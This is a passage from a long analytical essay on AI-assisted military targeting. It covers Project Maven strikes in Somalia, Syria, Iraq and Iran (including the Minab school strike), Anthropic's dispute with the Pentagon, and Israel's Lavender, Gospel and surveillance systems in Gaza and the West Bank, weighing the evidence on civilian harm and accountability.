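One incident near the date dividing the two periods could also change the result. In early December 2017, a drone strike on the village of Illimey killed five civilians, according to witnesses and a local official quoted by Defense One (2019). U.S. Africa Command (AFRICOM) released no record of a strike that day. If Airwars counted Illimey in the later period, moving it to the earlier one would reduce the rise in deaths per strike from 32 percent to about 5 percent. If Airwars counted it in the earlier period, moving it to the later one would bring the rise to about 70 percent.

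The totals also vary by source. Airwars includes alleged strikes that the United States has not declared, and the CIA neither confirms nor denies its own strikes. *Somalia*, a separate tally by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, lists 45 air and drone strikes in 2018, with two to eight civilians reported killed. By early 2020, AFRICOM had admitted only two civilian deaths in more than a decade of strikes (The Intercept, 2020).

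A US strike near El Buur, Somalia, killed a woman and a child on 1 April 2018. AFRICOM announced the next day that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and took a year to correct this. The Pentagon's inquiry found that the strike team had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023). No public evidence connects Maven with the strike, but the finding is a reason to examine those procedures closely.

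### The looser rules of 2017

Nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. For most of Barack Obama's presidency, American forces could target suspected al-Shabaab members only if they judged them a threat to the United States. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, the new directive let AFRICOM kill anyone it deemed an al-Shabaab member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes.

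The rise in American strikes in Somalia fits the timing of the change in rules better than the arrival of Maven. Amnesty International counted 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018. The largest increase came in 2017, when Maven was in Somalia only for the last weeks of the year.

Later years show the same pattern. The Nation's *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims* counted only 31 declared strikes under President Biden, although Maven was spreading through the armed forces. After Trump returned to office, AFRICOM carried out at least 124 strikes in 2025, according to DeCamp (2026), *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*. AFRICOM also stopped publishing assessments of civilian harm in 2025, so nobody can repeat the comparison from official figures.

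After Maven arrived in Iraq and Syria, American and allied bombing there fell steeply in 2018, because Islamic State had just lost Mosul and Raqqa, its main cities. This is crude evidence that Maven's arrival alone does not drive up strikes.

Maven's purpose was to find more targets faster, so it could still have caused some of the extra strikes, and a count of strikes cannot separate its effect from that of looser rules. The two may also have worked together. Under a rule of near certainty, a doubtful detection usually doesn't lead to a strike, but under a looser rule it can. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare strikes that drew on Maven's detections with strikes under the same rules that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes did. The article itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

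The data does weaken the opposite claim, that AI protects civilians. Shabibi found no evidence of such a benefit in Somalia, where Maven had its earliest chance to provide one. Palantir told the reporters that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". A member of the Maven team has argued that if the programme had moved faster, it would have saved ten Afghan civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 by an American drone strike that did not use Maven. That is possible, since a good detector might detect a child whom a tired analyst misses.

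### The strike at Barisha, 2019

One strike connects a Maven detection to particular victims. On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day at an olive press. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound, and the human observers missed the friends' vehicle. Maven's software detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

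On this account the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people decided that it was a threat. More accurate software would not have saved the men. Less accurate software might have, by missing the vehicle. A model's accuracy figures therefore do not measure this kind of harm. The outcome depended on how much a commander in the middle of a raid, with little time, needed to know about a newly detected vehicle before treating it as hostile.

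The military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results. Manson's book revealed Maven's role only in 2026, so Barakat could not have raised it when he made his claim.

### Iraq and Syria, February 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, in response to a drone attack that had killed three American soldiers in Jordan. That month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that Maven's computer vision had helped to identify the targets. This was the first time the American military had publicly linked AI to particular strikes. Iraq's government, which had not agreed to the February strikes, said they had hit its security forces and civilian sites.

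Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, was among those killed in Iraq when a strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identified him through an investigation with The Independent. Airwars also reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30 percent in desert like that of western Iraq. That figure doesn't establish that Maven failed in this strike, because the blast would have killed al-Rawi even if the software had identified the car correctly.

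According to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, the military accepted in late 2024 that the strikes had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, and in July 2025 it confirmed the death of one man. When asked in 2026 whether AI had played a part, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that it had at any point in the targeting, then said CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

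The two answers are hard to reconcile, and the second is probably more candid. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found that they do not cover the technology used in choosing targets. Neither al-Rawi's family nor Barakat got as far as a judge, so they did not face the obstacle TWAIL leads us to expect, in which courts turn claims away over consent, immunity or jurisdiction. The military investigated itself and kept no record that would let anyone show what the software had contributed.

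Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025, which did not explain the strike. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered them 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards repairs to their house. Since 2019, Congress has authorised the Pentagon to pay the families of civilians it kills, up to $3 million a year in total, without admitting fault. Al-Rawi's brother says the family got nothing, and CENTCOM declined to comment.

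## AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The first Maven models marked trucks and people in drone video over Somalia. By 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, the Maven Smart System could propose a target, suggest a weapon and a unit for the strike, and review the damage. It also contained Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. On the first morning of the war, an American missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

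Many people immediately blamed AI. Later evidence points mainly to an outdated military record, but it remains unclear whether the software made people less likely to check that record.

### What the software proposed and what people decided

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the system at a Palantir conference two weeks into the war. His account and others in Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, give roughly this sequence:

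1. Maven gathers the latest intelligence on one map.
2. An officer picks a target, or asks for a list of one type, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance.
3. Maven identifies the unit best placed to strike and suggests a direction of attack and a munition.
4. An officer approves the strike or rejects it.
5. Maven reviews the damage reports and draws up a new list within minutes.

Commanders had previously needed eight or nine separate systems for this work.

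Accounts of Claude's role differ. Klare writes that Maven and Claude together could generate and rank lists of targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarises documents and Maven uses the results alongside its other data. The two descriptions are compatible, because a system that ranks targets needs information about them. Summarising also carries risk, since a summary that omits the only document mentioning a school could mislead an officer as badly as a wrong recommendation. Nobody has shown that this happened at Minab. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he did not know how Claude was used.

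The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. A widely repeated figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours would put the opening day at about three times that average.

The first day's pace is probably weaker evidence of hurried checking than it seems, because planners choose fixed targets such as bases long before a war. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers look at them again in the last 24 to 48 hours. For 1,000 targets, that would still mean checking at least 20 an hour. Speed matters more later in a campaign, when Maven can replace a list in minutes and reviewers have no earlier work to rely on. Volume matters throughout, since 13 of 13,000 entries would be wrong even if 99.9 percent were correct.

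### From the database to the missile

The Pentagon has not published its account of the Minab strike, so the sequence has to come from leaks, images and outside investigations.

The school building used to be part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but Iran converted it to civilian use long before the war. Human Rights Watch (2026) places the school on the compound's inner border. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

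The New York Times reported that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates for the strike using outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Middle East Eye.

The compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that CENTCOM had compiled over decades. Former military officials told Albergotti that lawyers check this list and would have removed a known school. They were describing normal practice and did not claim to have seen the file on Minab. In the final review, a reviewer who noticed something odd could have asked for a software comparison of old and new satellite images, but nobody has said publicly whether anyone did. A reviewer who saw only a recent image labeled as a military site would have had little reason to ask.

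The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that ships and submarines launch at coordinates chosen beforehand. It can hit a particular building from more than a thousand kilometres away, but it cannot recognise a school. 28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran.

YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) summarises a UN fact-finding mission's findings on the attack, which took place between 10.30 and 11.30 in the morning. Investigators counted seven points of detonation across the school and the neighbouring base. Two munitions hit the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission concluded that the building was "the intended point of impact" and ruled out a stray missile. Greater accuracy would not have saved the victims, as was also the case at Barisha in 2019.

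Several kinds of evidence point to the United States. Weapons specialists identified the munition, and the investigative group Bellingcat worked out where a video of a diving missile was filmed. Amnesty International (2026) combined video and satellite images with interviews with three people who had direct information about Minab. President Trump first blamed Iran, and later suggested that Iran had Tomahawks too. Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report*, an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, that Iran is not known to have any.

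### How many people died

The figure usually cited from the UN investigation is 157 people killed at the school, 123 of them children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives this figure and adds that fifteen of the children were six years old. The mission's own total may be 156, since *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the mission counted at least 178 civilians killed in two strikes, 22 of them away from the school.

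Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, also put the death toll at 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. Those figures add up to 155, so either the list omits someone or the total is off by one. Earlier counts were higher. Iranian state media reported 168, and the UN mission's chair, Sara Hossain, gave a figure of more than 168 in March, according to the Geneva campaign group GICJ. Klare gave more than 170 in May. The later, lower counts are probably more reliable because they separate children from adults, and the prosecutor's also breaks down the adults.

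All of these figures depend heavily on information from Iran, where the mission could not work. Hossain told the Human Rights Council in September that the findings captured only part of the harm (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). Her team interviewed 73 witnesses, but its report also covered the Iranian government's killing of protesters.

### Whether AI was to blame

Suspicion fell on Claude partly because of reports only weeks earlier that American forces had used it in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and because of Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon. In March more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how extensively the military had used AI in the Iran strikes.

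Officials offered a different explanation, telling the New York Times on 11 March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who build target lists. They argued that AI would probably have caught the mistake, because software can compare thousands of satellite pictures and search public records faster than any staff. They also said that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed target it had known about for years.

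This is a good argument against the claim that Claude picked out a school, but a weaker one that Maven was not at fault. Albergotti's sources were former officials and people familiar with the campaign, and the Pentagon had an interest in defending a system it was using every day. According to Klare's summary of CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, which conflicts with the sources' account, the site had been added to an AI-generated list of targets without adequate human supervision. Both versions could be true if Maven drew on the old database when it assembled the list for the day. In that case, a person made the original mistake, and the software passed it on in a form that looked current.

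In September, Bloomberg reported that an internal review had cited staff's trust in Maven's recommendations and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reported that American officials knew within hours that US forces were responsible. PressTV is Iran's state broadcaster, so its account needs confirmation from other sources.

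Trust in the software is a plausible cause. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, trained cadets sometimes followed a machine's wrong advice even though they had no commander waiting for the next target. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, has warned that the same trust could make approval "a mere formality".

The staff cuts are a separate cause and would have mattered even without AI. In 2025 Hegseth's Pentagon began to dismantle the offices that the previous administration had built up to reduce civilian deaths. Staff in such offices are supposed to notice, among other things, when a building on the edge of a base gets its own gate. An article on the legal site Lawfare argued early on that the investigation should examine whether the cuts helped make the attack possible.

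To apportion blame, an investigator would need Maven's records for that day. They should show whether the system recommended the building, who approved it, how long that person looked at it and whether the entry included the date of its last check. CENTCOM could not say whether AI played a part in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, so such records may not exist or may not reach investigators. The evidence so far suggests that AI did not cause the original error, but it doesn't establish that the reviewers would have missed it without Maven.

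More use of AI might even have saved the children. Comparing old and new pictures of every fixed target before the war would have cost far less than one Tomahawk, which costs more than a million dollars. The military had the software, the pictures and years of notice. That it didn't run the comparison suggests it gave finding targets priority over re-examining old ones.

### Which war crime the UN report names

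The mission published its report, A/HRC/63/61, on 17 September. The passages quoted from it, and the UN's summary in Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), name the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone's press account says the United States "intentionally targeted" a school building, which sounds like a different crime, a deliberate attack on children. The mission's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is well below what a criminal conviction requires.

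The mission said the attackers aimed at the building but did not find that they knew it was a school. It attributed the error to poor verification, including reliance on old intelligence. It called this "beyond mere negligence" and found that the United States had acted recklessly, meaning it took a serious risk without regard to the consequences.

Lawyers have criticised the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris published a piece titled *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. One difficulty is that people usually call an attack indiscriminate when it is not aimed at anything in particular, but this one was aimed precisely at a building that the attackers apparently thought was military. Human Rights Watch partly answers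 this by pointing out that the prohibition covers any attack not directed at a specific military objective, and that nobody has offered evidence of one in or near the school grounds. On that view, the attackers' belief bears on whether anyone committed a crime, but the attack was unlawful either way.

Human Rights Watch says recklessness is enough for a war crime, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined that court. The mission's finding that the verification was inadequate has a stronger legal basis, because the customary law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to check a target. A search of business listings would have revealed the school, so it's hard to argue that the Americans met this duty.

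The mission named the same crime in a second strike that day, which hit a sports hall and homes in the town of Lamerd and killed 22 people. It attributed the strike to Precision Strike Missiles, a new American weapon that scattered tungsten pellets over the area. CENTCOM denies responsibility. The United States first used this missile in combat in the Iran war, so if the mission is right, the people of Lamerd were among the first attacked with it. No public evidence connects AI with their deaths.

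### What the families have received

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. On 19 May CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, as close as any official is known to have come to an admission. In July members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That week The Jerusalem Post relayed a CNN report of further delay (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). By mid-September the administration had neither directly accepted responsibility nor released anything from the inquiry.

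The midterm elections on 3 November do not seem to have changed this. Two weeks later, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) was still assessing the legality of the strike from the available evidence. The next day, their *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* addressed American accountability.

The UN mission called for full reparations. It also wrote to Washington three times without a reply, according to Shalev. No American offer to the families has become public. If the Pentagon spent its whole $3 million annual allowance for civilian victims on Minab, the money would come to about $19,000 for each person killed.

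An earlier American mistake ended differently. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had used old maps and databases that did not show the embassy had moved. No AI was involved, but the error was almost the same as at Minab. President Clinton apologised, the CIA's director publicly explained the mistake, and within three months the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the three dead. It later paid $28 million for the building.

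In the other case, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed. Iran could sue because both states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in treaties, including one on civil aviation. The aviation treaty does not cover a missile aimed at a building, and in 2018 the United States withdrew from a friendship treaty that had given the Court wider jurisdiction.

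The Belgrade comparison cannot isolate the effect of power, because China was a nuclear power but was also not at war with the United States, and states rarely compensate an enemy while fighting continues. The airliner settlement took eight years, so it is too early to conclude that the families in Minab will get nothing. The two cases do show that an outdated database need not prevent an apology or payment. They also support what the Marshall Islands cases suggested, that victims' chances in court depend on whether the stronger state has agreed to be sued.

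### Anthropic's limits and the people they covered

Anthropic had supplied Claude to the Pentagon through Palantir since late 2024. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval.

The Pentagon argued that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Commanders also have reason to worry that a company might object in the middle of a war. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable to fire weapons on their own, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do with data about ordinary people.

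On 27 February, the day before the war began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a phase-out period of up to six months, so Claude was still in Maven when the bombing started. Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation. By May the company could no longer serve the military, according to Klare, and the Pentagon had recruited others, including OpenAI, to replace it.

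Neither of Anthropic's limits would have protected the children in Minab. The surveillance limit covered only Americans, and the company supported the use of its models for lawful foreign intelligence. The weapons limit required a person to approve each attack. Officers prepared the coordinates for Minab and, by every published account, people approved the strike.

Conditions on how targets were checked might have helped, but the public quarrel was about other things. A supplier could ask that every proposed target carry the date when someone last verified it, that reviewers get a minimum time for each one, and that the system keep a log for investigators. Amodei's remark also shows a weakness in any such terms, because a company that does not know how a customer uses its model cannot tell whether the customer is complying. When a supplier refuses, the Pentagon can find another, as it did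 after Google's staff protested in 2018.

Anthropic's limit on surveillance depends on citizenship, though the company probably did not value Iranian lives less when it drafted these limits. Americans can sue over surveillance and vote for people who will regulate it, so a company has commercial and legal reasons to protect them that it does not have for people in Minab.

### Does Iran fit the claim?

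Iran is a poor example of a weak country used as a testing ground for AI. It has about 92 million people, builds its own missiles and drones, and could strike back at American bases. The United States did not choose Iran as a convenient place to try out Maven, which it had already used in Somalia, Iraq, Syria and elsewhere. The school was in danger mainly because it stood beside a naval base in a war. Iran's government bears some responsibility because it allowed a school to operate next to a military site. Amnesty International urged the government to move civilians away from such places.

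Iran's leaders had the military strength to retaliate, but the parents in Minab had no say in either government's decisions. They could not vote out the officials in Washington who ran the campaign, and had no court in which to sue them. They also had little power over their own rulers. The same UN mission found that Iran's government had committed crimes against humanity while suppressing protests that began in December 2025. The government published the names of 3,038 people killed, and restricted communications in ways that kept witnesses from coming forward.

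The evidence does not show that American officers accepted weaker checks because the people at risk were Iranian. The cuts to civilian-harm staff affected operations everywhere, and nobody has published a comparison of how often CENTCOM rechecks its targets in different countries. A fair test would compare the checks on the Minab target with those on targets near Americans or close allies, for example in the Gulf states that host American bases.

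Iran's prominence brought the strike far more attention than Barakat or al-Rawi's family received. Within seven months, the UN had investigated the strike on the school, members of Congress had written letters about it, and journalists and human rights groups had produced several reconstructions. This was partly luck, because the Human Rights Council had created the fact-finding mission in 2022 to investigate the Iranian government's violence against protesters, and its team was already at work when the missiles hit.

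## AI targeting and surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank

Israeli intelligence officers have said that AI software picked many of the people and houses they bombed in Gaza, and that their superiors let them accept its selections with almost no checking. By contrast, American officials have said that AI was unlikely to have caused the strike on the school in Minab.

The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and abducted about 240. Most of what the public knows about the software comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who writes for +972 Magazine, which is run by Israelis and Palestinians, and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. *‘Lavender’* (2024), his best-known investigation, draws on anonymous interviews with six officers who had used AI to find targets during the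 war.

### The Gospel

The Gospel recommends buildings to bomb. The military does not disclose what data the system uses. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) suggests that it searches intelligence files, such as satellite images, phone locations and informants' reports, and picks out places that appear repeatedly in the files on one militant. In Gaza that place would often be his family's home.

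The military has said that its researchers identify targets themselves, and that it aims for their identifications to match the machine's completely. That aim could make for a strict double check, but it could also push a tired researcher to agree with the software.

The Israeli army first used the Gospel in a short war in May 2021. Aviv Kochavi, then its chief of staff, said the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the Gospel produced 100 in a day, half of which the army attacked. In 2023, the army reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day, according to Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026). By mid-December the total had reached 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). These totals cover all targets, however the army found them.

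### Lavender

Lavender rates people. In earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers spent a long time checking the evidence of each one's rank and finding out where he lived. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such bombing, but it did not know who most of the junior members were.

Woodcock and Rehak, in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), say the army could draw on phone records and locations, camera footage, payments, movements and family ties. Ordinary classification software needs examples of both groups it must distinguish, but the army had some confirmed militants and no list of confirmed civilians. According to Rehak, a computer scientist, the army therefore used "positive-unlabelled learning". The software compares the known militants with everyone else, identifies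 what sets them apart, and gives almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resemble those militants. Officers choose a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target.

A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, gives examples of suspicious signs that a machine like Lavender could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone or address. Nobody outside the army knows whether Lavender used these signs. If it did, the war would have made changes of phone or address much less useful as signs, because most of Gaza's 2.3 million people fled their homes and many lost or swapped phones.

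About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. According to Abraham's sources, the only remaining check on a junior target was that he was male, which an officer could tell from his voice. An officer whom Abraham calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 people Lavender marked at its peak in about 206 hours.

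A 10 percent error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 mistakes, and the real number was probably higher. The check measured affiliation with Hamas, which also employed police and civil servants. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. On days when targets ran short, officers lowered the threshold, and the software began to mark police and rescue workers. B. said most mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and a check for a male voice would not catch that.

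Not all of the officers regretted this. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another officer thought junior militants were a waste of an analyst's time. Lavender was certainly used on far more people than the slower method it replaced. Human analysts also make mistakes, but the army has not published their error rate, so it is impossible to say whether Lavender was less accurate.

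### Where's Daddy? and the permitted deaths

Where's Daddy? takes names from lists such as Lavender's, tracks thousands of people at once, and alerts a targeting officer when one of them enters his family home. The officer then marks the house for bombing. One officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 names on his own authority because the number of attacks had fallen. Sometimes nobody checked again before the strike, and the man had already left.

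An officer also had to compare the expected civilian deaths with a preset limit. Sources gave the limit for a junior militant in the first weeks as 15 or 20 civilians, though it varied and was five at one point. For some senior commanders the army allowed more than 100. In earlier wars it had allowed none for low-ranking men. The software estimated the number of people in a house crudely. If half a neighbourhood seemed to have left, it counted a house of ten people as a house of five. Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save the expensive ones, and that the unguided bombs usually brought down the whole house.

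The limit on civilian deaths per strike mattered far more than Lavender's error rate. In one officer's example, a marked man is at home with ten relatives and the bomb kills them all. Across such strikes, militants would make up about 8 percent of the dead if Lavender were right nine times in ten, and about 9 percent if it were always right. More accurate software would have spared the men it wrongly marked and their families, but would hardly have changed who died in the other houses.

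### What the military denies and what others have confirmed

The military told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It told Abraham that its tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify every target. The AI Incident Database reproduces another statement in which the military "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. In November 2023, however, the military had acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets quickly.

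Elliott argues that both accounts can be true, because the military describes what it designed the tools for and the officers describe how they used them in the first weeks. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan say that lawyers and senior officers examine the recommendations later and sometimes reject them. Elliott doubts they had time to do this. The air force reported hitting 3,600 targets in its first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. If ten lawyers were on duty, which Elliott considers a generous guess, each would have had about 17 minutes per target.

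In a comment on the article, Cox, a former American military lawyer, objected that not every target needs a lawyer's review, especially in a large war, and that Elliott trusted anonymous sources too readily. Cox also thinks such tools can reduce harm to civilians. These are fair points about the arithmetic, but they do not address the officers' main allegation that nobody, lawyer or not, examined most junior targets closely.

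The New York Times confirmed in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike on an ordinary fighter. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had always acted lawfully.

+972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* discusses an Israeli army intelligence database which implied that 83 percent of Gaza's dead were civilians. In May 2025, when about 53,000 people had been killed, the database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. It surely omitted some dead fighters, but even if the army's public claim of about 20,000 militants killed were correct, the civilian share would be about 62 percent. The military disputed the reported figures, but in January 2026 its officials reportedly accepted a total toll of about 70,000, close to the Health Ministry's count.

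In September 2026, *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) introduced a documentary film based on interviews with 24 soldiers, mostly intelligence officers. The title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. One officer said he had known of hundreds of families going about their lives at home before he cleared the strikes that hit them. The army rejected the testimonies (CNA, *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza*, 2026). The film adds detail but does not independently confirm the earlier articles, because some of the same soldiers were sources for both.

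Woodcock and Rehak conclude that the use of Lavender violated the law of war. The law sets no maximum error rate, and a commander may lawfully cause some civilian deaths. But it requires attackers to check targets, as it did at Minab, and to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. The officers' own accounts support this conclusion. They said that commanders accepted doubt about individuals because average accuracy was good enough, and that they skipped checks to save time for more targets.

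### Did the software raise the death toll?

Ben Daniel argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. An Israeli newspaper reported that about 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets and had no approved list of 5,000. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings. Ben Daniel says AI solved the problem by producing enough targets to make mass bombing look like thousands of separate lawful decisions.

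The anecdote also supports the opposite conclusion, since a prime minister who does not care about targets can order bombing without them. The recorded daily death toll did not jump when the army began to adopt Lavender's lists. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 4,400 dead by 21 October 2023, two weeks into the war, and about 15,000 by the ceasefire of 24 November, or roughly 310 a day in both periods. The ground invasion began in the second period, so daily deaths from air strikes alone may have fallen.

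But B. said that officers ran through their targets quickly and were constantly pressed for more. Without Lavender, the bombing might have slowed, or the army might have bombed with even less reason. Abraham's earlier article, *Israel’s calculated bombing of Gaza reveals mass murder intent*, gives AI a smaller role, as one of three likely causes, alongside wider permission to bomb non-military targets and looser limits on civilian deaths. This fits the evidence better than Ben Daniel's claim. In Somalia, too, the Americans loosened the rules for strikes in the same year that Maven arrived, and the figures cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

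### Facial recognition

Amnesty International reported in 2023 that Israeli soldiers in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, used a system called Red Wolf at checkpoints. A camera scans each Palestinian who approaches and compares the face with a military database. The system then shows the soldier whether to let the person through, stop them or arrest them. If the database has no record of someone, the soldier can turn them back, and the system can add their face without their consent. Soldiers also add to these records with a phone app called Blue Wolf. In 2021 the Washington Post reported that units had competed for prizes for taking the most photographs. In January 2025 the photographer Avishay Mohar photographed a soldier scanning a man's face during a raid on the West Bank village of Al-Mughayer.

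The Israeli army put cameras along the road it had told civilians in Gaza to take when fleeing south. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that the army used software from the Israeli company Corsight, together with Google Photos, to look for people linked to Hamas. In November 2023, soldiers took the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha out of the crowd, beat him and questioned him. They later freed him and said there had been a mistake. Intelligence officers told the newspaper that the software struggled with grainy images and sometimes wrongly matched civilians to wanted men. Such an error is easier to correct than one from Lavender because a soldier at a checkpoint can check the person's identity card, but Abu Toha was still detained for two days.

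### The language model and arrests in the West Bank

+972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200 trained a large language model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted Palestinian conversations. Commercial models handled written Arabic but not the spoken dialects, for which hardly any text exists online. Everyday conversations with no intelligence value were therefore useful for training, and one source described an ordinary call about meeting outside a school as "gold".

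The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and it is unclear whether the army has used it. The unit wanted a system that could answer questions about particular people. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had staff working on the project as reservists, warned that such models often give answers that make no sense. Former American and British security officials said that Israel takes greater risks than their own agencies in using AI for intelligence analysis.

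The army was already using smaller models to transcribe and translate calls, so that a commander who speaks no Arabic can search them, and to pick out people who use words that suggest "troublemaking". It has also used them to predict who might throw stones during a raid. Sources said this had greatly increased arrests, and that a vague suspicion was often enough for administrative detention, in which the army can hold a person without charge for renewable six-month periods. One said that sometimes a division commander simply "wants 100 arrests per month in his area".

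The Israeli human rights group HaMoked counted about 1,300 administrative detainees just before the war and more than 3,000 in 2025. The war would have raised the number even without AI. The accuracy of the models hardly matters when the army needs so little evidence to detain someone. The military said only that professionals supervise its use of technology to ensure accurate intelligence.

### What the cloud companies supplied and withdrew

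Israel's army needed more computing power than it owned. OpenAI refused Unit 8200 direct access to its model, but the army later bought access to OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The Associated Press found in 2025 that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI tools in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack.

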